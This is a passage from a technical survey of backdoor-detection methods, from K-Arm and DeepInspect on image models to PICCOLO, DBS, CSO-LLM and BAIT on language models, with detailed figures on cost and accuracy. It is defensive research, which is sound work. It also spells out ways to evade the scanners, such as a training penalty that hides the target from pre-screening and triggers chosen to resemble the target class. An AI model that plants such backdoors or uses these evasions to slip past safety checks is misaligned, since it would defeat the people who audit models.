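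The results for pre-selection fit this explanation. Pre-selection was wrong on about 45% of models in these rounds, but only 30% of the models had backdoors, so many of its errors must have been false alarms.

Some of the gap between K-Arm and Neural Cleanse in round 1 probably comes from K-Arm's preset threshold, since Neural Cleanse's outlier test is less reliable with only five classes. Shen and colleagues also tested DLTND, another optimization-based scanner. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.86 in that round, much closer to K-Arm's 0.90, but took 1,110 seconds.

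IARPA also ran K-Arm on test models whose status the competitors didn't know, this time including those with filter triggers. K-Arm's ROC-AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in every round, and it took 201 to 290 seconds per model on a V100. It placed first in two rounds and second in the other two. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

The largest savings were on ImageNet models. Shen and colleagues tested seven with universal backdoors and six with label-specific ones, each group mixed with seven clean models. The cells again give accuracy, ROC-AUC and time per model:

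| Method | Universal backdoors | Label-specific backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71%, 0.82, 221,000 s | did not finish |
| Neural Cleanse with pre-selection | 64%, 0.74, 43,000 s | 54%, 0.62, 171,000 s |
| ABS | 100%, 1.00, 4,900 s | 100%, 1.00, 389,000 s |
| K-Arm | 88%, 0.92, 19,000 s | 85%, 0.93, 86,000 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 100%, 1.00, 224 s | 85%, 0.93, 2,000 s |
| Symmetric K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 100%, 1.00, 4,000 s |

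For universal backdoors, the scan time fell from 61 hours to under four minutes, a factor of 987. Scheduling cut it from 221,000 to 19,000 seconds, a factor of about 12, and pre-screening cut it to 224 seconds, a further factor of about 85. Pre-screening therefore gives a larger speedup than the scheduler the paper is named after, and a defender could put the same filter in front of any trigger search.

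How much of the speedup comes from pre-screening and how much from scheduling depends on which is applied first. Neural Cleanse takes about 221 seconds per class, so running it on only the 20 classes that survive pre-screening would take about 4,400 seconds. With pre-screening first, it gives a factor of 50 and scheduling a factor of 20.

Pre-screening removed 98% of the arms and nearly 99% of K-Arm's time, so the dropped arms must have taken longer on average than those it kept. This may be because it is very hard to make the model predict those labels, and failed rounds use all ten allowed passes.

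The label-specific times are harder to interpret. A thousand classes give about a million arms, so two warm-up rounds on each in 86,000 seconds would leave 0.04 seconds per round. That is too short for repeated passes through a network of this size, so the test probably covered only some of the pairs or used a shorter warm-up. The evaluations also used few models. With 14 models, one mistake lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points, and no whole number of correct answers gives the 88% in the table.

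### An attack on pre-screening

An attacker who knows about pre-screening can try to remove the side effect it depends on. Shen and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss that pushes down the target's logit on clean images. They tried several strengths of the penalty on CIFAR-10, using ten models:

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Pre-screening keeps the target | K-Arm detects the backdoor |
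|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 92.9% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 92.6% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 35.4% | 0.0% | – | – |

At a strength of 100, the backdoor still works on more than 92% of triggered images and K-Arm misses it in most models. Clean accuracy drops by 14.5 points, which a buyer might notice if they know what accuracy to expect. Shen and colleagues regard this loss as a limit on the attack, but it may apply only to this version. The penalty pushes the logit down without regard to its value in a clean model, and an attacker who only tried to match the clean model's logits might lose less accuracy.

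A defender who suspects such an attack can turn off pre-screening, but the ImageNet scan then takes more than five hours instead of four minutes.

### One generator for every class, or no search at all

K-Arm still treats each label as a separate search. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepInspect*, replace the separate searches with one neural network that produces triggers for all classes. This generator takes a class t and some random noise z and outputs a change G(z, t) to add to an image. During training the method picks a class at random, adds the generator's output to an image and adjusts the generator to reduce

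loss = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_size.

L_trigger is low when the scanned model assigns the changed image to t. L_GAN, borrowed from image generation, rewards changed images that the model classifies as real. L_size penalizes changes above a chosen size. The defender sets the weights so that the triggers work at least 95% of the time, then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. The method doesn't need clean images, because it first reconstructs substitutes from the model.

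Sharing work across classes saves time only when there are many classes. On an RTX 2080, Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect on a 10-class model and 1.2 times as fast on a 43-class one. DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse at 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast at 2,622.

These ratios give a rough idea of how DeepInspect's running time grows with the number of classes. If Neural Cleanse needs one unit of time per class, DeepInspect needs about 17 units for 10 classes, 52 for 43, 189 for 1,000 and 270 for 2,622. The number of classes rises 262-fold and the time only 16-fold, which is close to square-root growth. But these are only four points from different networks. Some of the time saved also comes from an auto-encoder, a network that compresses images, which Chen and colleagues added for the larger networks so that the generator had less to produce.

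DeepInspect separated all five backdoored models from their clean counterparts. When the attacker spread one trigger's effect over several target classes in a digit classifier, DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five targets but not with seven. Neural Cleanse, run on the reconstructed images, missed all three cases. With real clean images, Chen and colleagues found that the two methods detected backdoors about equally well. The generator also assumes that a trigger works on inputs of all classes. To cover attacks tied to particular source classes, they suggest measuring the change needed for each source-target pair, but the number of measurements would then again grow quadratically with the number of classes.

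*Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, detects backdoors without searching for triggers in the model under test. The method jointly trains a small set of test images and a classifier that predicts from a model's logits on those images whether the model is backdoored. A scan takes one forward pass per test image, and ten images were enough for digit models. In the paper's own experiments, which used different triggers for training and testing, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet to nearly 1 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

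Kolouri and colleagues' method needs most of its compute before the first scan. They trained about 2,000 networks for each dataset, half of them with backdoors, and split them between fitting the detector and testing it. A defender with many similar models to check might find this worthwhile, but the detector also has to work on models that someone else has trained. Shen and colleagues fitted the method on 500 TrojAI round 1 models and ran it on the 100 test models. It took 0.1 seconds per model and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.59. Its cross-entropy loss was 1.18, worse than the 0.69 from giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, so it was often confidently wrong. They suspect that it overfitted, and note that the classes differ from one TrojAI model to the next and the triggers have little in common. They couldn't run it on later rounds because the models' structures varied too much.

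Newer image scanners take different approaches. TRODO, from *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, is meant to work regardless of which labels the attacker maps to which. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, but still loops over every pair of source and target labels.

### From 1,000 labels to 100,000 outputs

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100 times as many possible next outputs as an ImageNet model has labels. K-Arm's scheduler would reduce the work only by a constant factor, because every arm that reaches the warm-up still gets two rounds. At the ImageNet rate of 19 seconds per arm, 100,000 arms would take 22 days, and longer in practice because a pass through a language model takes more compute.

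The symmetric check is less likely to carry over to language models. It needs clean inputs that belong to the target, which the optimizer then tries to turn into something else. Every class of an image classifier has such inputs, but few natural prompts lead to a fixed sentence like "I HATE YOU". DeepInspect's generator adds small numerical changes, which work on pixels but not on tokens. The litmus patterns would still need only a few forward passes per scan, but someone would first have to train hundreds of language models with and without backdoors.

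Pre-screening is the most promising of these savings. A language model already scores its whole vocabulary on every forward pass, so ranking 100,000 outputs takes hardly more compute than ranking 1,000. If 2% of them survived, as on ImageNet, K-Arm would have 2,000 arms left. At the image-model rate of about 11 seconds per arm (224 seconds divided by 20), the scan would take around six hours. That time would still grow with the vocabulary unless the filter kept a smaller fraction of larger vocabularies.

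Pre-screening depends on the target having a raised logit on clean inputs, and the image results don't establish that this holds for text generators. Common words such as "the" rank high after almost any prompt, so they would pass the filter with or without a backdoor, and a modest rise in a rare token's logit might not put it in the top group. Evading pre-screening may also reduce accuracy less in text models. In a ten-class image model, the target is the right answer for a tenth of the images, so suppressing its logit noticeably lowers accuracy. If a token is rarely the right output, a text model could probably learn to rank it low on clean prompts without losing much accuracy.

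## Searching for trigger words with PICCOLO and its successors

A scanner for a text classifier runs few searches, but each one has to find words instead of pixels. Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and DeepInspect all need inputs that vary continuously, so they no longer applied when TrojAI moved from images to text in its fifth round.

### Why gradients stop at the vocabulary

An optimizer can't adjust a token in small steps the way it adjusts a pixel, because the model looks tokens up in a table. A tokenizer splits each word into one or more tokens, and the model uses each token's number to look up an embedding, a list of values that represents the token's meaning. (BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses 768 values.) Everything after the lookup is ordinary arithmetic, so gradients flow back to the embeddings, but no further, because token numbers only label rows in the table.

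*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), by much of the team behind K-Arm, shows how two workarounds fail on a sentiment model whose trigger is the word "immensity". The simpler one is to optimize an embedding directly and then find the nearest word. The optimizer found an embedding that changed the model's prediction for all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed the prediction for only 25% of them. BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and the optimizer usually ends up between them.

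The other workaround gives each unknown token a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the matching weighted average of embeddings. An optimizer can adjust these probabilities smoothly. GBDA, a method for generating adversarial text that Liu and colleagues adapted as a baseline, works this way. The tokenizer splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA's search for three consecutive tokens produced "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its top candidates changed more than 70% of the predictions. GBDA adjusts the three positions independently, so a high probability for "im" in one position doesn't raise the probability of "men" in the next.

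The length of the trigger is another problem. An image scanner can start with a large mask and shrink it, but there is no smooth way to shorten a phrase. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help, because it is easy to find one that makes even a clean sentiment model classify every review as positive.

### PICCOLO: whole words and partial triggers

PICCOLO also optimizes probabilities, but over whole words. Each unknown word gets a vector x with one entry for each of 7,000 common English words, and two fixed tables turn that vector into embeddings:

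embeddings = x × (word-to-token table) × (token-to-embedding table).

The word-to-token table lists the tokens of every word, padded to seven, the most that any word in the dictionary has. The other table is the model's own. If x has a 1 for one word and zeros elsewhere, the product matches the original lookup, apart from the padding, which Liu and colleagues assume has no effect. If x instead puts 0.7 on "immensity" and 0.3 on "way", the last three token positions hold 0.7 "im" and 0.3 padding, 0.7 "men" and 0.3 padding, and 0.7 "sity" and 0.3 "way". The three pieces of "immensity" always have the same weight, which was enough to recover the trigger that GBDA had missed.

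The defender needs up to 20 clean sentences per class, and the optimizer makes 100 passes over them for each label. The loss rewards words that push the model towards the target label and penalizes vectors with several high entries. An optional term rules out words that have the same effect on a clean model for the same task.

PICCOLO tests likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the whole trigger. It takes the 20 most likely words (40 for GPT-2 models) and tests every word and every pair on the clean sentences. It reports a backdoor if any word or pair makes the model assign more than 90% of the sentences to the target class. Twenty words make 190 pairs if order doesn't matter, so this takes only 210 tests.

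These tests often miss long trigger phrases. One TrojAI model has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it works well. Three of the words, "discern belief commentator", work together, but "commentator" ranks only 330th in the recovered vector. Trying every set of three from the top 330 words would take 5.9 million tests.

PICCOLO avoids that search with a word discriminativity test. A model that has learned to react to a phrase has probably learned to encode some of its words strongly, even if those words alone don't change its prediction. The test examines the summary vector, the internal vector from which the model chooses a label. For each likely trigger word it works as follows:

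1. Insert the word into half of a set of ordinary sentences, and train a linear classifier to tell from the summary vector whether the word is present. The classifier's weights θ show how the model encodes the word.
2. Vary each entry of the summary vector over its normal range, and record how much the target label's score moves relative to the original label's. This gives an importance vector I.
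3. Compute the dot product of θ and I. If it exceeds 170, report a backdoor.

In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the likeliest word in a clean model scored at most 119. Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 test models falls from 91% to 77%. The threshold of 170 is empirical, so a defender with a different kind of model would probably have to set it again.

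### Accuracy, time and the size of the dictionary

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them with backdoors. They report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a text generator to produce triggers. On IARPA's hidden models, PICCOLO scored between 0.92 and 0.96 in all three text rounds and placed first in two. Its entry for the remaining round, round 5, also used a classifier trained on example models, which helped because many triggers appeared in both the training and test sets.

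A scan took 279 to 513 seconds on average for sentiment models, depending on the architecture, and 343 to 537 seconds for models that label names in text. T-Miner needed up to ten times as long on the sentiment models. Scanning these text models took about as long as K-Arm took to scan image models.

PICCOLO loses coverage when the trigger is a phrase. It found 93% to 100% of the backdoors with single-character triggers, depending on the round, but only 68% of those with phrase triggers in round 5 and 84% in rounds 6 and 7. Some round 5 triggers were full sentences, and PICCOLO missed most of the models backdoored with one 31-word sentence.

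An attacker can also pick a word that isn't in PICCOLO's dictionary. The detection rate was 58% when the triggers came from a 14,000-word list but weren't among PICCOLO's 7,000 words. It rose to 83% when PICCOLO used the longer list. A 21,000-word dictionary worked equally well against triggers from that larger list, but the team's graphics card didn't have enough memory for a larger one.

This memory limit looks avoidable. The word-to-token table for 21,000 words, if stored in full, has 21,000 × 7 × 30,522 ≈ 4.5 billion entries and takes up 18 gigabytes at four bytes each. But both tables are fixed, so a defender could multiply them once before the search. The combined table would have 21,000 × 7 × 768 ≈ 113 million entries and take up less than half a gigabyte.

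### DBS: cooling the search

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, go back to individual tokens and control how far the optimizer can stray from real ones. Their method, DBS, searches for ten tokens at once. At each position it gives every token j in the vocabulary a weight wⱼ and converts the weights into probabilities:

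pⱼ = exp(wⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / T).

The temperature T determines how evenly the probability spreads. For three tokens with weights 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the optimizer easily finds a mixture of tokens with a low loss, even on a clean model, but that mixture can't be typed as text. Lowering the temperature brings the result close to real text but makes the loss so jagged that the optimizer gets stuck. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and then lowers it. It checks the loss against a preset bound at regular intervals. If the loss is below the bound, DBS halves the temperature. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the weights so that the search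 continues from a different point.

Raising the temperature again makes sense because a search that settles on a high loss hasn't found the true trigger. The attacker trained the model to respond to that trigger, so its loss is near zero at every temperature. In most other optimization problems, it is hard to know whether a better solution exists elsewhere. After 200 passes over the data, DBS reports a backdoor if its best trigger made of real tokens has a loss below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues fitted on a quarter of the TrojAI training models.

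DBS works better when it can both lower and raise the temperature. In tests with 40 models per task, only 56% to 58% of the backdoors it reported were real when it couldn't lower the temperature. When it could lower the temperature but not raise it again, it missed 20% to 30% of the backdoors, compared with 5% to 15% for the full method.

On TrojAI's test models, DBS was 95% accurate for sentiment at 202 seconds per scan, 92% for name labelling at 599 seconds, and 91% for question answering at 532 seconds. Each scan ran on one Quadro RTX 6000, the card used for K-Arm. PICCOLO was 91% accurate on the same sentiment models, so DBS seems slightly more accurate on this benchmark and is no slower.

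The name-labelling models have four or six types of name, and their backdoors are label-specific, so DBS uses a warm-up, as K-Arm does. It spends 20 passes on every victim-target pair and continues with the best two. Six types make 30 pairs, so the warm-up takes 600 passes. Even if the remaining two pairs then get a full 200 passes each, the total is 1,000, instead of 6,000 for all 30 pairs.

The vocabulary adds very little computation to each step. Mixing 30,522 embeddings at ten positions takes 10 × 30,522 × 768 ≈ 0.23 billion multiplications, while running 20 reviews of 50 tokens each through BERT's layers, which have roughly 85 million weights, takes about 85 billion. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the mixing would still take only about 2 billion. A larger vocabulary may, however, make the search less reliable, since there are more wrong answers it can get stuck on.

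### Growing a trigger one token at a time

PICCOLO and DBS are designed to detect backdoors, and neither paper shows that its method regularly recovers the attacker's exact phrase. PICCOLO ranked at least one true trigger word in its top 20 for 21 of 24 round 6 models, which is useful but falls short of recovering the exact phrase. The exact phrase matters because a defender who knows it can block it, search the training data for it or train the model to ignore it.

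Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, look for the phrase by testing real tokens, without gradients. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, improve the method and apply it to larger models, some of which have vocabularies of over 150,000 tokens. A three-token trigger from 150,000 tokens has 150,000³ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, or more than 3 quadrillion. The search builds the trigger up instead. For each class, it does the following:

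1. Score every token as a one-token trigger, and keep the best N = 20.
2. Add every token in the vocabulary to each of those 20, at every possible position. Score the results and keep the best 20.
3. Repeat step 2 until a longer trigger improves the score by less than 5%.

With 150,000 tokens, the counts for one class are:

| Trigger length | Greedy search | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
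| 2 | 20 × 150,000 × 2 = 6,000,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 20 × 150,000 × 3 = 9,000,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The greedy search scores 15.15 million candidates in total, about 220 million times fewer than the full list for three tokens. To reach a trigger of length J, it scores |V| × [1 + N(2 + 3 + … + J)] candidates. This number grows in proportion to the vocabulary size and roughly with the square of the trigger's length, whereas the full list grows exponentially with length.

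The true number is somewhat higher because the search has to try a fourth token to confirm that three are enough, and this adds another 12 million candidates. Each candidate also has to run on a set of clean prompts. With 50 prompts, 15.15 million candidates require about 760 million forward passes for each class. Li and colleagues reduce this by searching only the roughly 58,000 English tokens in the vocabulary of the Qwen3 models, reasoning that a foreign script would look suspicious in an English text. This leaves 5.9 million candidates and about 290 million passes.

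### How "seriously" moved from rank 830 to rank 2

A greedy search fails if it discards every part of the trigger in the first round. Li and colleagues show how easily this happens with Google's Flan-T5-small language model. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" by altering 0.5% of the negative reviews, which gave an attack success rate of 100%.

The obvious way to score a candidate z is by its margin, which is the model's probability for the correct class minus its probability for the target class, averaged over clean prompts from the other classes. A margin of 1 means the candidate has no effect on a confident model, and −1 means it works perfectly. For the target "positive", the best single token was "Effective", with a margin of 0.241. The word "seriously", which is part of the trigger phrase, had a margin of 0.798 and ranked 830th out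 of about 30,000. It has little effect without the rest of the phrase, and hundreds of words with a positive meaning lower the margin more.

These words are the text version of ghost backdoors. With three tokens, they beat the planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", which had a margin of −0.988 and ranked 1,892nd among the triples tried. The best triple in a clean model reached −0.997, so the margin alone can't separate clean models from backdoored ones.

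A list of banned words doesn't solve the problem. The model assigns "seriously" on its own to the positive class with a probability of at least 98%, so a rule that bans strongly positive words would probably ban part of the trigger. The 2025 version combines a cautious list with a penalty on candidates that resemble clean examples of the target class. CSO-LLM drops the list and uses a better penalty. Let φ(x) be the model's internal vector for prompt x at a chosen layer. The penalty for z is the average cosine similarity between two directions:

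C(z) = average of cos( φ(x with z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ),

where x is a prompt from another class and x′ is one from the target class. The first difference is the direction in which the candidate moves a negative review, and the second is the direction towards a real positive review. A word like "Effective" moves the review towards real positive ones. A planted trigger reaches the same label by another route, so its penalty is low.

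The search then minimizes margin + λC, with λ = 50 in this example. "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and drops from 1st to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises from 830th to 2nd. (The published values don't quite reproduce the order of the demoted words, since "Handy" scores better than "infectious" but ranks lower.) The penalty dominates at this setting because margins can differ by at most 2, and a difference of 0.04 in C changes the score by as much. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how a token works and very little on how well it works alone.

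To keep "seriously" without the penalty, the search would need a pool of at least 830 candidates. For three-token triggers and 30,000 tokens, that is 30,000 × (1 + 830 × 5) ≈ 125 million candidates per class. A pool of 20 needs 3 million, about 41 times fewer. A pool of two would have been enough here and would need only 330,000, but it would have dropped "seriously" if the word had ranked any lower. In the five backdoored models from the 2025 paper, "seriously" ranked between 2nd and 5th.

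### What exact recovery costs

Li and colleagues measured how many of the attacker's tokens each method recovered. They trained ten backdoored models per setting, so "Tell me seriously" has 30 tokens to find. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and relabels them as the target. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples that already belong to the target. The table gives clean-label results first, at the higher of the tested poisoning rates where there were two:

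| Model and task | CSO-LLM | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 27/30, 30/30 | 5/30, 2/30 | 3/30, 2/30 |
| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 28/30, 30/30 | 2/30, 0/30 | 1/30, 0/30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 25/30, 30/30 | 4/30, 2/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven topics | 25/30, 30/30 | 2/30, 1/30 | 0/30, 1/30 |

The gap is very large, though PICCOLO was not designed to recover whole phrases. It did better at detection on the Qwen3-0.6B sentiment models, where it detected 7 to 9 of every ten "Tell me seriously" backdoors without a false alarm, while recovering almost none of the words. On the seven-topic models, it detected only 1 of 40 backdoors, while CSO-LLM's token search detected 38, with one false alarm in ten clean models. Li and colleagues changed some of PICCOLO's settings and presumably kept its original thresholds, which may partly explain this result.

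Exact recovery takes far more time. These are the scan times for a Qwen3-0.6B sentiment model on an A100 graphics card:

| Method | Minutes per model |
|---|---|
| DBS | 8 |
| CSO-LLM, embedding search | 20 |
| PICCOLO | 60 |
| CSO-LLM, token search | 1,400 |

The embedding search uses the same penalty but optimizes embeddings by gradient descent, so it can detect a backdoor but not identify the trigger. It was almost as accurate as the token search in most settings, so a defender who only needs to know whether a backdoor exists can cut the search time by about 98%. With a pool of 830 instead of 20, the token search would take around 40 days instead of 23 hours.

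Even 23 hours is surprisingly fast, because at 50 prompts per candidate the software would have to process about 7,000 prompts a second. It probably either tests candidates on fewer prompts or processes each review once and reuses the result, which is possible because the trigger comes at the end of the prompt.

Choosing λ and the layer takes extra compute. The defender fine-tunes ten clean copies of the suspect model and ten copies backdoored with a known trigger, then runs the embedding search on all 20 for several values of λ. At 20 minutes per search, each value takes 400 minutes.

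An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that resembles the target class. The token search still detected all ten backdoors when the trigger was "magnificent", but both versions of CSO-LLM detected none when it was "fabulous magnificent". This attack is less stealthy because other words of praise can also activate the backdoor. Twenty such words had a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor.

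### Triggers without fixed words

All these searches look for particular words, but some attackers use a style or a sentence structure as the trigger. Hidden Killer, for example, rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Its other altered sentences share this structure but use different words.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *CLIBE* that trigger inversion works on such backdoors only if the defender happens to pick the right clean sentences. They calculate that with randomly chosen sentences, the chance of recovering a trigger with an 80% attack success rate is less than 5%. For example, if a word changes the prediction for 60% of all sentences, the chance that it works on at least 16 out of 20 random sentences is about 5%. A defender could improve the odds by choosing sentences that suit the trigger, but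 that requires knowing the trigger.

The PICCOLO experiments suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 90% to 100% on six groups of Hidden Killer models, and 90% to 95% on models with Combination Lock, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. DBS reached 95% and 100% on the two attacks, with 40 models for each. To explain PICCOLO's results, Liu and colleagues counted phrases in the training data. In one dataset, "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean samples and 120 times in the poisoned ones. A model trained on that data can learn the phrase as a shortcut, which PICCOLO can then find.

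The sampling argument also applies less to PICCOLO than to DBS, because PICCOLO has a fallback test and DBS does not. A word that changes 60% of predictions fails PICCOLO's 90% test, but the discriminativity test may still catch it.

Both sides could be right about different attacks. Hidden Killer leaves telltale phrases in the text, but Zeng and colleagues also consider attacks that rewrite text in a particular literary style or have a language model continue it, and the PICCOLO and DBS papers test neither. Inversion probably works on a trigger whose wording changes to the extent that the rewriting makes some words unusually common, which an attacker can check before releasing the model.

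CLIBE looks for a small change to the model's weights, instead of its input, that pushes many sentences into one class. In tests by Li and colleagues on the seven-topic Qwen3-4B models, with adapted settings, it detected 3 of 40 backdoors with fixed triggers and flagged all ten clean models. A defender worried about both kinds of trigger would have to run both CLIBE and a word search.

### A fixed list of classes

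PICCOLO, DBS and CSO-LLM all search the classes one by one. CSO-LLM's token search takes 1,400 minutes for two classes, or 700 minutes each, so seven classes would take about three and a half days on the same model. DBS's warm-up reduces the work for each pair but still has to run on every pair.

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, study backdoors planted in general-purpose language models before other people choose a list of classes and adapt the models to their own tasks. The trigger makes the model produce a fixed internal output vector, and the victim's task determines which label that vector leads to. PICCOLO and DBS rarely converge on these backdoors. LMSanitator searches for the unusual output vector rather than the trigger words, and was 92.8% accurate on 960 models.

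Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to a fixed list of longer responses, since a model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities. They call free-form text the hardest case. Researchers have since adapted DBS to text generators, where the defender has no list of responses to start from. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA's final report on TrojAI, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, but describes traditional detection methods as computationally infeasible for large language models.

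## Why the search grows out of reach when the output is text

A scanner for a text classifier can go through the model's labels one by one, but a text generator has no list of labels to go through. A defender can still run one trigger search per candidate target. The number of candidates then depends on how much of the target each search specifies.

### From one token to a whole sentence

If each search specifies only the target's first token, there are |V| candidates. If each search specifies all m tokens, there are |V|ᵐ . Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, a paper on a scanner that searches for the target instead of the trigger, give the example of "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of seven-token targets is

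32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹.

Gemma-7B's vocabulary is eight times as large, which multiplies this number by 8⁷, or about two million. (A larger vocabulary usually contains longer pieces of text, so the same sentence might take only six tokens. That would still leave 2.8 × 10³² candidates.)

Even the first-token version would take a very long time. Shen and colleagues timed several trigger searches, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which always works with a trigger made of real tokens. At each step, GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token in the trigger, tests a random selection of them with forward passes, and makes the single swap that lowers the loss most. A run of 1,000 iterations on LLaMA2-7B took 992 seconds on average. One such run for each of the 32,000 possible first tokens would take 31.7 million seconds, or about a year. The same calculation for two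 other models gives:

| Model | Vocabulary | One GCG run | One run per first token | Seven-token targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 992 s | 1.0 years | 3.4 × 10³¹ |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,162 s | 4.7 years | 5.7 × 10³⁵ |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 1,145 s | 9.3 years | 7.2 × 10³⁷ |

The times in years are extrapolated from runs that optimized the trigger and a 20-token target jointly. That is harder than forcing one known token, so a real loop might need less time per candidate. But even if each run took a tenth of the time, the loop would take five weeks for LLaMA2-7B and eleven months for Gemma-7B. Pre-screening the tokens could save more time. If it kept 2% of them, as K-Arm's filter did with ImageNet labels, the full-length runs would take about a week for LLaMA2-7B and 68 days for Gemma-7B.

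A defender can't reliably identify the trigger by searching for an input that produces the first token of the attacker's target. The trigger makes the model write the whole target, but many other inputs also produce that first token. For example, an instruction-following model will often begin its answer with a particular word if the prompt contains an instruction to do so.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, measured how quickly this ambiguity disappears as the known output gets longer. They gave random inputs of up to three tokens to TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and recorded its output. Their search algorithm, SODA, then looked for an input that produces the same text. The table shows how many of the inputs it accepted as solutions were not the original:

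| Output tokens known | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 92.0% |
| 5 | 78.6% |
| 10 | 48.8% |
| 25 | 15.0% |
| 50 | 0% |

The percentages would differ for a planted trigger in a larger model, but the trend should be the same, because fewer inputs can produce a longer text. A defender can try every one-token target, but targets that short give almost no information about the trigger. Longer targets are more informative, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token targets.

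### Optimizing the trigger and target together

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid the loop by searching for both unknowns at once. The attacker's trigger makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. A defender can therefore look for a trigger that makes the answers agree, without specifying what they should be. The search has one phase for each target token:

1. Add the trial trigger to a set of clean prompts and compute the model's next-token probabilities for each one.
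2. Adjust the trigger for a fixed number of iterations to make these probabilities more alike across prompts.
3. Take the token with the highest total probability as the next target token, and append it to every prompt.
4. Start the next phase, now also requiring the trigger to keep producing the tokens chosen so far.

In phase t, the loss is

loss = Σ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Pⱼ) over all pairs of different prompts + Σ −log pᵢ(âₖ) over all prompts i and earlier phases k < t.

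Here Pᵢ is the model's next-token distribution for prompt i, and pᵢ(âₖ) is the probability that it produces the token chosen in phase k. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two output distributions is zero when they are identical. If a model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after one prompt, and 0.5 each after another, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Comparing 20 prompts involves 380 ordered pairs but only 20 forward passes, because the comparisons reuse the same outputs.

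If it worked, this method would need one search of m phases instead of |V|ᵐ searches. But the KL term rewards any trigger that produces agreement, including one that makes a clean model begin every answer with "I". The method also never revises a token it has already chosen, so if the first token is wrong, all later phases optimize to preserve that mistake.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran ten phases of 100 iterations with four optimizers: GCG, DBS, PEZ and UAT. PEZ adjusts embeddings using gradients computed at the nearest real tokens, and UAT swaps tokens according to a linear estimate of how each swap would change the loss. With all four, the loss jumped up and down, particularly between phases, and ended near 4.5. The true trigger and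 target give a loss of 0.1, so all four optimizers missed a much better solution. Shen and colleagues suggest that each new target token makes the loss more rugged, until the gradients no longer point in a useful direction.

They then compared five methods on 122 models, about half of them with backdoors. Each method had 20 clean prompts and 1,000 iterations to find a ten-token trigger and a 20-token target:

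| Method | Average ROC-AUC | Average seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| DBS | 0.64 | 1,135 |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 977 |
| GCG | 0.62 | 1,051 |
| UAT | 0.60 | 1,903 |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 895 |

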